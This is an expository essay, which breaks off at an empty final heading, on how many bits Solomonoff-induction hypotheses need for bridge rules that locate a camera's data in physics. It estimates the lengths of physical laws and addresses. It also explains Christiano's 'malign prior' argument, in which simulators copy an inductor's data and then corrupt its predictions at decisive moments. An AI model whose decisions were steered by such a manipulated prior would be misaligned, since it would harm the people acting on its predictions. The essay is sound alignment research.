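# The cost of bridge rules: how many bits it takes to locate an observer's data in the physical universe

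## Induction over a data stream, and the claim about cost

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. It describes a reasoner, the inductor, that receives a sequence of bits, called its data stream, and predicts the bits that come next. The data stream might come from a single camera, for example. The inductor's hypotheses are computer programs that output bits, and it gives shorter programs more weight. No physical machine can carry out the procedure exactly, because no algorithm can determine in general what every program will eventually do, but theorists study it as an ideal case of learning from data.

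The laws of physics, run forward from the beginning of the universe, give a history of fields and particles in which one camera is a minute detail. A program that uses those laws to predict the camera's bits also needs instructions for finding the camera and for turning the physical state there into bits. Kosoy and Appel call these instructions bridge rules in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, an article about agents that reason about a world they belong to. Bridge rules make the program longer, and the theory of induction gives longer programs less weight. Some theorists think this penalty is large enough that the true account of the world gets less weight than strange rival hypotheses, in which the inhabitants of another universe write out the same data somewhere easy to find.

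### The Solomonoff prior

Fix a universal machine U, meaning a computer that can imitate every other computer. It reads its program from one tape and writes its output on another, without ever erasing what it has written. The Solomonoff prior, or universal prior, gives each finite string x the weight

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

where the sum runs over all minimal programs p that make U write an output beginning with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. A program is minimal if no shorter initial piece of it already does the job. Without that condition the sum would count the same program again for every string of idle bits at its end. To predict, the inductor takes a ratio: the probability that a 1 follows x is M(x1) divided by M(x).

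*Algorithmic probability* (Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi, 2007) interprets the powers of two in the formula as coin-toss probabilities. If each bit on the program tape is set by tossing a fair coin, any particular program of length ℓ comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ), and M(x) is the probability that the machine's output starts with x. The paper's example is a string of one hundred 1s. Tossing a coin for each bit of the string produces it with probability 2^(−100), about 10^(−30), the same as for any other string of that length. The string is far more likely to appear when the tosses are run as a program, because a short loop that prints 1s is enough to produce it.

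Neth (2022) points out in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that the formula builds in two assumptions, that a string deserves more weight if a simpler program outputs it and that it deserves more weight if more programs output it. Suppose one program of 100 bits outputs x, and so do 1,024 programs of 110 bits. The longer programs together weigh as much as the short one, so the shortest program is only a rough guide to the total. Leonid Levin proved in 1974 that, for programs that print a string and halt, the total exceeds the shortest program's term by at most a constant factor. For growing sequences, which are what an inductor sees, Hutter and colleagues give a looser bound, in which the discrepancy in bits grows no faster than the logarithm of the length of the data.

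A discrepancy of that order hardly matters if two explanations differ by thousands of bits, but it may decide the outcome if they differ by a few dozen. Many programs compute the true physics and find the camera in slightly different ways, and many compute a universe with simulators in it, so a careful comparison uses the total weight of each family.

The sum can also account for chance. In *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, Troiani and Murfet (2026) distinguish deterministic programs from samplers. A sampler contains a probabilistic law and uses further bits on the program tape as coin tosses to draw outcomes from it. A physical theory with irreducible randomness can enter the prior as a sampler. Its length then includes a noise term, which counts the coin tosses needed to reproduce the random events that affect the data stream.

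### From bits to odds

Since the weights are powers of two, a difference in length converts directly into odds. Ten extra bits divide a program's weight by 1,024, and 30 extra bits divide it by about a billion. In the podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (AXRP, 2022), Kosoy uses a figure of 100 bits, about the length of twelve characters of plain text. If a rival program is 100 bits shorter than the true account, the odds in its favour are 2^100 to 1, or roughly 10^30 to 1, and the inductor is practically certain that the wrong program is true.

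Observations change these odds only when the programs assign them different probabilities. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* sets out a Bayesian form in which a hypothesis's posterior weight is proportional to its prior weight times the probability it assigned to the data. If two hypotheses assigned the same probability to all the data so far, those factors cancel and the ratio of their weights stays at its prior value. For example, a 30-bit gap between them is still 30 bits after a year of footage that both predict equally well.

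A longer program can quickly overtake a shorter one if it predicts the data better. If one program outputs every bit of the stream correctly, and a rival 1,000 bits shorter treats each bit as a coin toss, the rival's relative weight halves with every bit that arrives. The two are level after 1,000 bits, and the longer program leads by about a billion to one after 1,030. A shorter program can therefore keep its advantage over true physics only if it predicts the data just as well.

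In 1978, Solomonoff proved a general bound on the inductor's total prediction error. Suppose that a computable probability distribution μ generates the data, and let K(μ) be the length in bits of the shortest program for μ. The squared differences between the inductor's probability for each next bit and the true probability, summed over the whole infinite stream, have an expected total of at most K(μ) × (ln 2)/2. If the true account takes 1,000 bits, including the bridge rule, the bound is about 347, equivalent to being completely confident and completely wrong 347 times. By this measure, the length of a bridge rule seems to matter little, since a camera produces 1,000 bits in an instant.

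Kosoy and Appel raise this retort against their own position and answer, in part, that rare mispredictions can still be important. A program that predicts well while running a hostile computation could make its few errors on the bits that matter. The theorem limits the total error but not when it occurs, so an inductor could predict a camera almost perfectly for years and go wrong at the one moment when someone acts on the prediction. I think this is why a few hundred bits deserve attention.

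Every length in this debate depends on the choice of the machine U. In *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) state that priors based on two different machines differ by a constant factor, which is determined by the length of the code that makes one machine imitate the other. That factor can be large enough to outweigh a difference of a few dozen bits.

### Christiano's camera

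Much of the debate goes back to a 2016 blog post by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, "What does the universal prior actually look like?". In its central example, people in 2020 build a camera for an AI system, collect a sequence of bits from the camera and condition the Solomonoff prior on them. They then use the resulting predictions to make economically significant decisions.

Christiano observes that this data stream is not especially natural from the standpoint of fundamental physics. To generate it, a program has to capture how the camera works, how it is embedded in the physical universe and how it moves through space. The program also has to specify the camera's precise location among the many in the universe. Even if the sensor were a perfectly natural physical object, the program would still have to distinguish it from all other such objects. Picking out the Earth among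 the planets takes some bits, and picking out this particular sensor takes many more. Christiano does not give a total in this passage. The natural description is much shorter than existing compression algorithms, but long enough that some other program might improve on it.

The honest hypothesis is the program that computes the true physics and reads the data stream from where the camera records it. Its bridge rule consists of an address, which gives the place and time, and a readout, which turns the physical state there into bits.

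Simulating a whole universe can be the shortest way to predict the data from one camera. Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, explains why, using the example of predicting what a person will type next. One program simulates the person and the immediate surroundings, another simulates the Earth, and another simulates the universe from the beginning of time. The prior takes account of a program's length and ignores its running time, and the initial conditions of the universe are simpler than those of a planet with people on it. The universe program therefore needs fewer bits to specify its starting point. Some of this saving is lost because the program needs more bits to pick out the typing. Xu expects that step to be very complicated in a simulation of everything, while it is easier in a simulation built around the typist.

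### The simulators and the premises

Xu adds one more candidate, a program that computes a different universe whose inhabitants have reason to simulate ours. This is a simulator hypothesis, and Christiano argues that such programs probably dominate the prior when someone uses it for an important decision. Very short programs can define lawful universes, and in some of these intelligent life will evolve and spread. The inhabitants may discover that their physics is simple and infer that their behaviour affects the Solomonoff prior. They can then look for output channels, the places from which a short program would most likely read its bits. There they write the data stream that an inductor in another universe is observing. They copy it faithfully until a decision they care about, then change the prediction to suit themselves, which is why many posts on the subject have the word "malign" in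 their titles. A false prediction refutes the simulator hypothesis, but Kosoy told AXRP that by then the inductor may have done something irreversible.

The argument could fail for reasons unrelated to bridge rules. The post *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* objects that the prior is uncomputable, so beings in a computable universe cannot calculate it or simulate anyone who uses it exactly. They would have to reason about an approximation, and it is unclear whether influencing the approximation would get them what they want from influencing the prior itself. Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, doubts, among other things, that simulators would evolve early enough or care enough about other universes to try to influence the prior. Wyeth still finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument.

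Bridge rules enter the argument as the source of the simulators' advantage in weight. Set out as premises and a conclusion, the claim about their cost runs as follows:

1. The honest hypothesis needs a bridge rule, because the laws of physics do not single out any observer or any camera.
2. That bridge rule is long.
3. Simulator hypotheses need fewer bits to link their universe to the same data stream, because the simulators can choose an output channel that is easy to specify.
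4. The honest hypothesis therefore starts with less weight than the simulator hypotheses, and stays behind for as long as both predict the same data.

Premise 1 is the least controversial, at least for an inductor whose hypotheses must output its own data stream. On premise 2, Kosoy and Appel think the bridge rule probably takes more bits than the laws of physics, though they have not calculated this. To illustrate premise 3, Kosoy contrasts the pixels of a camera, which are very complex to describe in terms of basic physics, with something like the spin of an electron, on which simulators could record the same bits.

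The step to the conclusion needs more than a short output channel. A simulator hypothesis also has to contain the laws and starting conditions of its own universe, and its inhabitants have to select this data stream out of all those they might copy. If they devote one part in 1,024 of their output to it, for instance, that choice adds 10 bits. Write L, S and B for the lengths of the honest hypothesis's laws, starting conditions and bridge rule, L′, S′ and C for the laws, starting conditions and output channel of the simulator hypothesis, and T for the bits that go into selecting the data stream. Leaving aside noise and the number of programs in each family, the honest hypothesis starts behind only if

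L′ + S′ + C + T < L + S + B.

The inequality depends on how B compares with C + T, not on B alone. When the laws and starting conditions are equal on both sides, a bridge rule of 1,000 bits leaves the two hypotheses with equal weight if C + T is also 1,000 bits. But if the bridge rule is only 50 bits and C + T is 10, the honest hypothesis has about a trillionth of the other's weight.

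## What a bridge rule must specify

Whether that inequality holds depends on what exactly goes into the bridge rule. Hutter (2010), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, divides a hypothesis into two programs. One of them, q, generates the whole universe as a long string of bits u, which Hutter likens to the data file of a high-resolution 3D film running from the big bang to the big crunch. The other, s, has access to this string and extracts the observations o from it. On a universal machine U,

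U(q) = u and U(s, u) = o.

Here o is the data stream. A pair (q, s) is perfect if it reproduces every bit observed so far. Among the perfect pairs, Hutter's rule selects the one with the smallest total

Length(q) + Length(s)

and uses it to forecast the bits still to come.

The program s is the bridge rule. In the inequality, Length(q) is L + S and Length(s) is B. A simulator hypothesis has the same form, with a q that computes the simulators' universe and an s that reads their output channel. Hutter's rule keeps only the shortest pair, while the Solomonoff prior sums over all pairs. Both count a bit in s as much as a bit in q.

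In *Observer localization in multiverse theories*, Hutter (2011) adds the observer's location, s, to a theory because a theory can contain a perfect record of our universe and still predict nothing. A program that writes out every binary number in turn is one example. Hutter argues that adding the location is both necessary and sufficient to avoid such "theories of nothing".

### Five ingredients

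In Hutter's account, a complete theory has to specify the initial conditions, how the state evolves, the observer's location, random noise and the observer's perception ability. The initial conditions and the evolution make up q, which is what physicists normally mean by a theory of the universe. The location and the perception ability make up s and correspond to the address and the readout respectively, although the line between them is loose. A camera's orientation, for example, is partly about where it is and partly about what it records.

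Noise belongs to neither program. If the laws are probabilistic, q becomes a probability distribution Q over universes, and s becomes a distribution S over the observations that a given universe produces. Together they assign some probability P(o) to the data that the camera actually recorded, and the total to minimise becomes

Length(Q) + Length(S) + log₂(1/P(o)).

The last part is the noise term. Random events that don't affect what the camera records add nothing to it, because P(o) sums over all the universes in which the camera records the same bits. Hutter illustrates the formula with the binary digits of π. A theory that treats them as coin tosses needs t bits of noise to specify t digits. A program that computes π is somewhat longer than one that describes a coin, but it needs no noise bits, so its total description is shorter once the string is long enough.

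It is fairly clear which bits count as the observations for a camera, but less clear for a person. Hutter suggests that the signals in the optic nerve and the other sensory nerves could serve as the data stream. Leuenberger (2017), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, objects that damage to the visual cortex changes what a person experiences while the signals from the eyes stay the same, and therefore takes the state of the whole brain as the data. The two choices require different readouts. A comparison between hypotheses is fair only if all of them must output the same data stream.

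### A toy universe

A cellular automaton can serve as a small artificial universe to show how the bits of a bridge rule add up. It is a grid of cells that change state in discrete steps, with a fixed rule that determines each cell's next state from its present state and those of its neighbours. In this example, the grid has 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, every cell is either 0 or 1, and the automaton runs for 2^20 steps, about a million. The program q consists of the rule and the starting pattern. The data stream is the state of one cell, read at every eighth step from step 300,000 onwards.

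The program s needs 10 bits for the cell's row and 10 for its column. The starting step takes another 20 bits, since there are about 2^20 steps to choose from, and the interval of eight takes about 5. The program also needs a reading routine that runs the automaton to the starting step, then repeatedly outputs the cell's state and advances eight steps. The routine's length depends on the machine but is the same for every cell. The bridge rule comes to about 45 bits plus the routine, and it yields more than 93,000 bits of data.

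A cleverer code cannot make the address much shorter for most cells. There are 2^40 combinations of a cell and a starting step, but fewer than 2^30 programs shorter than 30 bits, so fewer than one combination in 1,024 can have a description under 30 bits. The exceptions are simple to specify, such as the corner cell at row 0 and column 0, read from step 0. Simulators would look for an output channel among these exceptions, but people installing a camera have no reason to care how many bits its position takes.

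An address can specify a landmark instead of coordinates. For example, the program could search the history for the first cell to stay at 1 for a hundred steps in a row and start reading there. Leuenberger calls Hutter's s "observation localisation and extraction" and notes that s can perform any computation on the history of the universe, not just copy out a piece of it. The length of the address is the number of bits the shortest method takes.

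### A sensor that moves

If the sensor moves across the grid at a steady speed in one direction, s needs perhaps 10 more bits for the speed and direction. If the sensor changes course at arbitrary moments, s must specify each turn, with 20 bits for the time and 2 for the new direction. Ten turns add 220 bits, or about 200 with a code that uses the fact that the turns come in order.

The worst case is a sensor that moves to a random neighbouring cell at every step. After eight steps its position is uncertain by about 5 bits, and s must supply those 5 bits to obtain a single bit of data. Listing the data outright would take fewer bits, so a bridge rule of this kind explains nothing.

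The bridge rule needs these bits because the sensor is a moving point that the automaton's laws don't describe. Suppose instead that the sensor is a 5-by-5 pattern of cells that the automaton's rule carries across the grid. Then q already determines the path. The bridge rule has to locate the pattern only once. At each reading, it then searches the cells near the last known position, finds the pattern and reads the cell at a fixed place inside it. Describing the pattern takes at most 25 bits, and the search routine adds a fixed number more. The path adds no bits, however irregular it is, as long as the pattern stays recognisable and no second copy comes close enough to be mistaken for it. If the sensor wears down or someone repairs it, s needs a looser description of the pattern or a list of exceptions.

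A real camera is more like the pattern than the point. It travels with the Earth around the Sun, perhaps on top of a robot. Because the laws of physics produce these movements, a hypothesis doesn't have to list the camera's path, but only if it includes a description good enough to identify the camera from one moment to the next.

Hutter gives a similar example from astronomy, in which the data are all the astronomical tables available in 1600. A geocentric model describes the planets roughly as they appear from Earth, so its s is simple. A heliocentric model has a simpler q, but its s must convert positions relative to the Sun into positions as seen from a moving planet. If both models fitted the tables perfectly, the heliocentric one would be better only if its q saved more bits than the conversion added to its s. In fact, the heliocentric model is also more accurate, so it doesn't need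 the bits that the geocentric model uses to correct its errors.

### Shifting complexity between physics and bridge

Complicated physics with a simple bridge and simple physics with a complicated bridge can often explain the same data. *Building Phenomenological Bridges* (Bensinger, 2013) gives the example of an imaginary reasoner, Cai, which receives a sequence of cyan, yellow and magenta and tries to predict the next colour. Cai's hypotheses describe a world of nine tiles, each white, black or grey. Cai is the middle tile, and the colours come from the four tiles next to it.

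In one hypothesis, each shade of tile always produces the same colour, but the law by which the tiles change has several exceptions. In the other, the law is simple. Neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades, and nothing else happens. The bridge rule has an exception instead, because a grey tile to the north looks the same as a black one. Both hypotheses fit everything Cai has seen, but they make different predictions about what comes next.

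A theory of induction that ignored the complexity of the bridge would allow absurd hypotheses. Bensinger's example is a universe consisting of a single apricot, with a separate rule connecting each of its atoms to some complex experience. A theory that penalized complex bridges too heavily would err in the opposite direction, favoring a physical world made of objects shaped just like the observer's mental states.

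The dividing line can also move without changing what a hypothesis predicts. The standard model of particle physics has about 20 constants that physicists have to measure, and a program for it lists them in q. A theory in which universes with all possible constants exist can leave them out of q, but then s must specify which of these universes the observer is in. Similarly, in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every outcome of a measurement occurs in some branch of the universe, so the bits that would otherwise count as noise go into s to specify a branch.

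Hutter considers the extreme case of a short program that runs every computable universe. To find our universe in the output, the new bridge rule must contain q, the program for ordinary physics, followed by the original bridge rule s. The total length is Length(q) + Length(s) plus a constant. This is only slightly more than before, but nearly all of it is now in the bridge rule.

The length of a bridge rule depends on what counts as physics. Kosoy and Appel think the bridge rule is probably longer than the laws, but this assumes the conventional division, in which q describes one universe with its constants filled in. The inequality between the honest hypothesis and the simulators does not depend on that choice, because it compares total lengths.

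### The name, and some related ideas

Hutter uses the term "observer localisation". The term "bridge rule" comes from writing connected with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It goes back at least to Bensinger's post, which developed ideas that MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky first posted on Facebook. Bensinger notes that physical hypotheses are about atoms or quantum fields, while sense data arrive as something like red or green, so a reasoner needs a rule for comparing the two. He calls this rule a bridge hypothesis if the reasoner treats it as uncertain and revises it as evidence comes in.

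A bridge hypothesis is broader than Hutter's s, since it may also connect a decision to the movement that follows, or an experience to the hardware that produces it. It also emphasises translation over location. Cai has to work out how to translate tiles into colours, but assumes that it is the middle tile. Finding the right tile among a vast number of others matters at least as much when counting the bits a bridge rule needs.

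Bensinger (2014), in *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, worries that permanently separating physical hypotheses from bridge hypotheses could lead designers to give one kind the wrong penalty for complexity. Hutter's sum offers one way to avoid this, because it applies a single measure of length to both. Bensinger does not see how to eliminate bridges altogether, because an agent without them would collect data but never use it to change its beliefs.

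Later work divides the problem differently. In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, a MIRI technical report, Soares (2015) never uses the word "bridge" but asks how to locate an agent inside the environment that computes it, which is close to the address problem. The report also describes a problem called ontology identification, which resembles the readout problem but concerns goals. Suppose an agent's score depends on how much diamond it makes, where diamond means carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Calculating the score requires finding the carbon atoms in a computer model of the world whose inner workings may look nothing like atoms, just as a readout has to find a camera's pixels in the same sort of model. Kosoy and Appel's "bridge transform" is instead a mathematical operation that takes a hypothesis and determines, roughly, which computations the physical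 universe in it carries out.

Philosophers of science had used similar language long before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics* explains that, for Ernest Nagel, one theory reduces to another if its laws follow logically from the other's. If the reduced theory contains a term that the other lacks, such as temperature, the derivation also needs bridge laws, which connect the two vocabularies. A readout similarly connects the state of a field to a bit. But bridge laws are general. A law that relates temperature to the motion of molecules covers every sample of a gas, whereas a bridge rule needs an address to single out one camera. Nagel's account has no counterpart to that address.

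A bridge rule this specific also avoids a well-known philosophical objection to Nagel, because the rule for one camera need not account for how other cameras work. The objection is that very different physical systems can have the same property, as when both humans and octopuses feel pain, so there may be no single law that connects the property to physics.

The address is closer to what philosophers call a centred world, a possible world together with a marked individual and time. David Lewis argued in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979) that propositions, understood as sets of possible worlds, cannot capture everything a person believes. In one of his examples, two gods know every fact about their world, but neither knows which of the two gods they are. They lack self-locating beliefs, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) defines as beliefs about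 one's own position in the world, in contrast to beliefs about how the world is in itself. An address supplies this kind of information as a program, which has a length. Lewis's framework doesn't assign lengths to centres, so it doesn't make a centre less probable because its description is longer.

The need for a bridge rule is separate from the problem of quantum measurement, as Hutter says repeatedly. The toy automaton needs a bridge rule even though it contains no quantum mechanics. Hutter also sets the measurement problem aside by counting only direct observations, such as a camera's footage of an instrument dial, from which physicists then draw conclusions about an electron.

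### Do short programs really divide this way?

Hutter's formalism assumes that a hypothesis has two parts, but the Solomonoff prior covers every program that outputs the data, whatever its structure. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, writing about using the prior to reason about one's place in the world, distinguishes two assumptions behind the division and calls them "world and claw". The claw is the part of the computation that extracts somebody's observations from a simulated world.

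The work-tape assumption is that the shortest programs for an observer's data make the machine simulate a world and extract the data from it. The input-tape assumption is that one stretch of the program codes for the world and a separate stretch codes for the extraction. A program could satisfy the first assumption without the second, but then nobody could hold the physics fixed and compare the lengths of the bridge rules alone.

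Carlsmith considers the work-tape assumption likelier than the alternative, but is not confident in it. One argument for it is that a long data stream takes more bits to write out than a set of physical laws with directions for finding the data. Similarly, the formula for the Mandelbrot set and the position of a small region take far fewer bits than a detailed picture of that region. Carlsmith finds this plausible but notes that writing out the data and specifying physical laws are just the two methods that come to mind, and there may be many other ways to compress the same data. Another argument is that we are observers in an external world, and Solomonoff induction converges on the truth. Carlsmith thinks this comes close to assuming what it is supposed to prove. It also relies on more than Solomonoff's theorem guarantees, which is that the predictions become accurate, because a program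 can predict accurately without containing anything like a world.

Carlsmith challenges the input-tape assumption by describing an observer whose location the physics happens to encode. An extraction program could treat the string of bits that specifies the world as a set of coordinates, and read the data from the place they indicate. In the toy universe, s might use the first 20 bits of q as the cell and the next 20 as the starting step. If this instruction took 10 bits, it would save 30 bits compared with a written address, and the weight of that one cell would rise by a factor of about a billion. The instruction would still be a separate piece of the program. Carlsmith suspects that an even shorter program might interleave the world and the extraction, so that the same bits help to specify both.

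Letting s reuse any part of q probably matters less than it seems to. The counting argument from the toy universe still applies. For any given q, fewer than one address in 1,024 has a description under 30 bits. Reusing the physics gives a few places very short descriptions, but it saves almost no bits in locating a typical camera.

Interleaving has a limit too. Write K(q, s) for the length of the shortest program that outputs both q and s, and q* for the shortest program that outputs q. The chain rule of algorithmic information theory states that

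K(q, s) = K(q) + K(s | q*)

up to a constant that depends only on the machine, where K(s | q*) is the length of the shortest program that produces s when q* is available to it. If a program determines both a universe and a way of reading it, then specifying them one after the other costs at most a fixed number of extra bits.

No comparable theorem supports the work-tape assumption. A program might predict the camera's data from a partial or distorted model that does not determine a universe, and its length could not then be split into physics and a bridge rule. If such a program matched the data with fewer bits than L + S + B, it would outweigh the honest hypothesis even if no universe contained simulators.

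## How many bits the laws and the address take

Testing the inequality requires numbers for L, the length of the laws, and for the two parts of the bridge rule. Theorists have published rough figures for the laws and the address, but these are at best guesses at an upper limit. Writing a program that does a job proves that the job needs no more bits than that program has. Proving that no shorter program would work is much harder, and *The program is still there* (2026) notes that no general procedure can certify a program as the shortest.

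That paper is about how hard it is to find short programs. One of its examples is Rule 30, a cellular automaton with a single row of cells. The central cell changes chaotically from step to step, yet a 74.5-bit program produces its first 500 values. Anyone who saw only those 500 bits might well conclude that no shorter description existed. Estimates of description length based on how complicated the data look can therefore be too high by a large factor.

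### The laws of physics

Hutter gives the most explicit estimate, about 160,000 bits for the standard model of particle physics together with gravity. The equations fit on one line, and the 20 or so constants fill the rest of a page. A second page defines the symbols and operations, and a third gives the underlying mathematics, from the natural numbers to set theory. Turning these three pages of formal logic into a C program that simulates the universe takes several more. Hutter allows about ten pages in all, or 20,000 characters at eight bits each.

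Such a program would be naive and extremely slow. Hutter conjectures that the shortest program on a universal Turing machine is much shorter, perhaps a tenth as long (16,000 bits). These figures are rough rules of thumb, and Hutter lists some reasons to distrust them. The axioms are probably inconsistent as they stand, and it is not obvious how to turn them into a working simulation. String theory is more elegant, but a program based on it would also have to specify how the extra dimensions are folded up, and Hutter expects the total to be about the same.

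A much lower figure results from counting only what physicists cannot explain. Nielsen, Surlykke and Rugh, in *Seeking inspiration from the Standard Model in order to go beyond it*, asked how much information is left for a deeper theory to account for. If experimenters have measured a constant as k with an uncertainty of Δk, the paper counts

log₂(k/Δk)

bits, which is roughly the number of binary digits that the measurement has fixed. A constant known to one part in a million contributes 20 bits. The paper adds a few more for constants that are surprisingly large or small.

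By this method the constants take 143 to 155 bits, more than a third of them for the masses of the electron and its two heavier relatives. Choices of structure add 21 bits. The number of dimensions, for instance, takes 3 bits, because three of space and one of time is one of nine options of similar or lesser complexity. Gravity adds about 10 bits. The paper gives the total for the standard model as roughly 200 bits.

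The count rises as measurements improve. Physicists had not yet found the Higgs boson when the paper appeared, and they now know its mass to about one part in a thousand, which adds 10 bits. A bigger reason for the gap between 200 bits and Hutter's 16,000 is that Nielsen and colleagues leave out general physics and the mathematics needed to define a field theory. They accept that teaching these to a layman or an alien would take a huge amount of information, but consider it irrelevant to a theory's scientific value. This information matters for the Solomonoff prior, because a program must include any mathematics the universal machine does not already supply.

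The constants probably make up a small part of the program. Hutter notes that for models whose predictions vary smoothly with their constants, each constant needs only about ½ log₂ n bits after n observations. With a trillion observations, each constant would need about 20 bits, so 20 constants would need about 400. On Hutter's figures, most of the 16,000 bits therefore encode the mathematics of the laws, and their number depends heavily on how briefly the chosen machine U can express it.

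Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Complexity and Intelligence* gives the complexity of the whole universe as "500 bits, or whatever the size of the true laws of physics", but includes no calculation. It later describes an imaginary 400-bit universe as being as compact as ours. The 500-bit figure is best read as a placeholder for "a small number", not as independent support for an estimate in the hundreds of bits.

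None of these estimates lists the starting conditions, S, separately, but S could be small. *Does the universe in fact contain almost no information?* defines the complexity of a quantum wavefunction as the length of the shortest program that calculates its value at any given point to any required accuracy. That program can be short even if a table of the values would be infinitely long. So if the universe began in a state with a simple formula, S adds little to L.

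### Counting stars, planets and people

Hutter's program for the laws does not mention stars or people. They emerge when the program runs, and the address has to find one of them in the result. Hutter suggests sorting all the stars that have ever existed by their date of creation and giving the Sun's place in the list. The visible universe has about 10^11 galaxies with about 10^11 stars each. If stars last 5 billion years on average and the universe is 14 billion years old, about three times as many have existed as exist now. The Sun's place in the list then takes

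log₂(3 × 10^11 × 10^11) ≈ 75 bits.

Picking out the Earth among eight planets takes 3 bits, and picking out one person among 7 billion takes 33. The total is 111 bits.

The result depends little on the astronomical estimates. Without the factor of three, it would fall by less than 2 bits, and with a hundred times as many stars it would rise by 7. The number of people is less well defined, because 7 billion is the population at one time and the program would also need a date. A list of everyone who has ever lived would not need a date, and if it had 100 billion names, the last step would take 37 bits instead of 33.

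Hutter concludes that differences in address length are tiny compared with differences in predictive power between theories. The Sun-centred model, for example, lengthened the address by 3 bits because it made the Earth one of eight planets, but its better predictions save 3 bits almost at once. The same reasoning explains why physicists can accept a huge universe in which humans occupy an arbitrary place.

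The honest hypothesis cannot make up for the length of its address in this way against a simulator hypothesis that predicts the same data, and 111 bits correspond to a factor of more than 10^33 in probability. Even an address under 1 per cent as long as the laws can determine which hypothesis is more probable, particularly if the two hypotheses have laws of similar length.

### Coordinates

Hutter mentions coordinates as an alternative that needs more bits, "but still only very few", and does not work out the number. It is easy to calculate. The observable universe is about 93 billion light years across, or 8.8 × 10^29 millimetres, and about 13.8 billion years old, or 4.4 × 10^20 milliseconds. To give a position to the nearest millimetre and a time to the nearest millisecond, the program needs

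3 × log₂(8.8 × 10^29) + log₂(4.4 × 10^20) ≈ 298 + 69 = 367 bits.

The greatest precision that seems to make physical sense is the Planck scale, where physicists expect current theories of space and time to fail. The Planck length is about 1.6 × 10^(−35) metres and the Planck time about 5.4 × 10^(−44) seconds. In these units, the three positions take 615 bits and the time takes 202, for a total of about 818 after rounding. Going from millimetres to the Planck length multiplies the precision by more than 10^31 but only slightly more than doubles the length of the address. The program also has to mark where each number ends, which might add a couple of dozen bits.

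This calculation is somewhat circular because it locates the Earth within the observable universe, which is defined as the region from which light has had time to reach the Earth. The Earth is therefore at the centre, and a program that measured from there would have the Earth at position (0, 0, 0) and would hardly need an address. But the laws of physics do not single out that point, so a program has to measure from some place that is simple to specify in the region it computes. If that region is larger than the observable universe, the coordinates need more digits.

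The sum also assumes that the program computes a single history. *Complexity and Intelligence* argues that if the program computes every quantum branch, finding the Earth takes about as much information as listing the positions of all the atoms.

With one history and a region no larger than the observable universe, the address is far shorter than either of Hutter's figures for the laws. It would be longer than the laws only if they took a few hundred bits, which would require most of the mathematics to be built into the universal machine. Kosoy and Appel's view that the bridge rule is probably longer than the laws must therefore depend mainly on the readout, or on a much larger universe.

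### The cost of recognising things

Hutter's list produces a shorter address than coordinates because it skips the empty space between the stars. But a simulation computes fields and particles, so to find the star with a given number, a program has to go through the whole history and decide which clumps of gas count as stars and when each one formed. It then has to do something similar for planets and people. The 111 bits cover the three index numbers but not the routines that make the lists.

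Call such a routine a recogniser. If it takes R bits and accepts N things in the history of the universe, then an address that uses it has a length of about

R + log₂ N.

With coordinates, R is close to zero because every cell of space and time counts, and log₂ N is 367. With Hutter's list, log₂ N falls to 111, but R is unknown. A program can also search for the first thing with some property, so it needs no index. All the bits are then in R, because the property has to be specific enough that nothing else in the universe has it earlier.

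Coordinates take 367 bits, compared with Hutter's 111. The difference is 256 bits, or 32 characters of text. If the recognisers for stars, planets and people together take more than that, coordinates are the shorter address. It's hard to believe that 32 characters could define a star, a planet and a human being in terms of quantum fields, so Hutter's 111 bits are probably too low an estimate of the whole address. The correction is at most a few hundred bits, because coordinates could be used instead.

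An address can also mix the two methods. For example, the program could find the Sun by its place in the list, which takes 75 bits, and then use coordinates within a box 300 million kilometres wide, about the width of the Earth's orbit. Each of the three spatial coordinates takes 48 bits to the nearest millimetre, and the time since the Sun formed takes 67 bits to the nearest millisecond. The total is 286 bits plus a recogniser for stars. This uses fewer bits than plain coordinates if the recogniser takes fewer than about 80 bits, which is slightly more than the 74.5 bits that the program for Rule 30 takes.

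Recognisers can be crude, so they take fewer bits than they first appear to need. The list of stars doesn't have to match an astronomer's. If a simple rule about density also accepts a thousand other objects for every real star, the index grows by only 10 bits. The rule has to accept the Sun, but its other mistakes matter only through the length of the list. Because space is so empty, even a very rough filter may be worthwhile. One that discards all but one cell in 10^30 shortens the index by 100 bits, so it reduces the total if it takes fewer than 100 bits to write.

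For living things, the nearest published figures measure the complexity of the organism. *The unreasonable likelihood of being* (2025) puts the information in a protocell, a primitive forerunner of the cell, at about 10^9 bits. Its 500 genes, each 1,000 base pairs long at 2 bits per pair, account for only about a million of these. Most of the total comes from a computer model of a whole cell, whose compressed code occupies about 140 megabytes. The paper calls estimates of this kind "inherently fuzzy", because the size of the code is only an upper limit and simple universal laws might generate the same thing from far fewer bits.

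A recogniser for cells, let alone for people, need not be close to a billion bits long. The code for a cell model has to reproduce the cell's chemistry, but in the honest hypothesis the laws of physics have already produced the cell. The recogniser only has to distinguish the cell from its surroundings well enough to keep the list reasonably short.

Identifying an object by a unique property instead of by its index rarely saves many bits. By the same counting argument as in the toy universe, most objects have no description much shorter than their index number, whatever properties the descriptions use. The oldest star in the universe may have a very short address, but the Sun is an ordinary star of middling age, and a description that singled it out would probably take about as many bits as its index number.

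A program could also search for the data stream itself. It would contain the opening stretch of the camera's footage, apply the same readout at every place and time, and continue reading from the first match. The opening stretch must carry about 367 bits of information to rule out 2^367 other cells. This address is as long as the coordinates, and the program must be given some of the data it was supposed to predict.

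The recogniser and the readout may also share some of their bits. If the description a bridge rule uses to track a moving camera can also find cameras, the address adds only an index. With 10 billion cameras in the history of the universe, the index would take about 33 bits. The description could be long, since it has to refer to the physical state of a device, but the program would need to contain it only once.

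### A megabyte of observations

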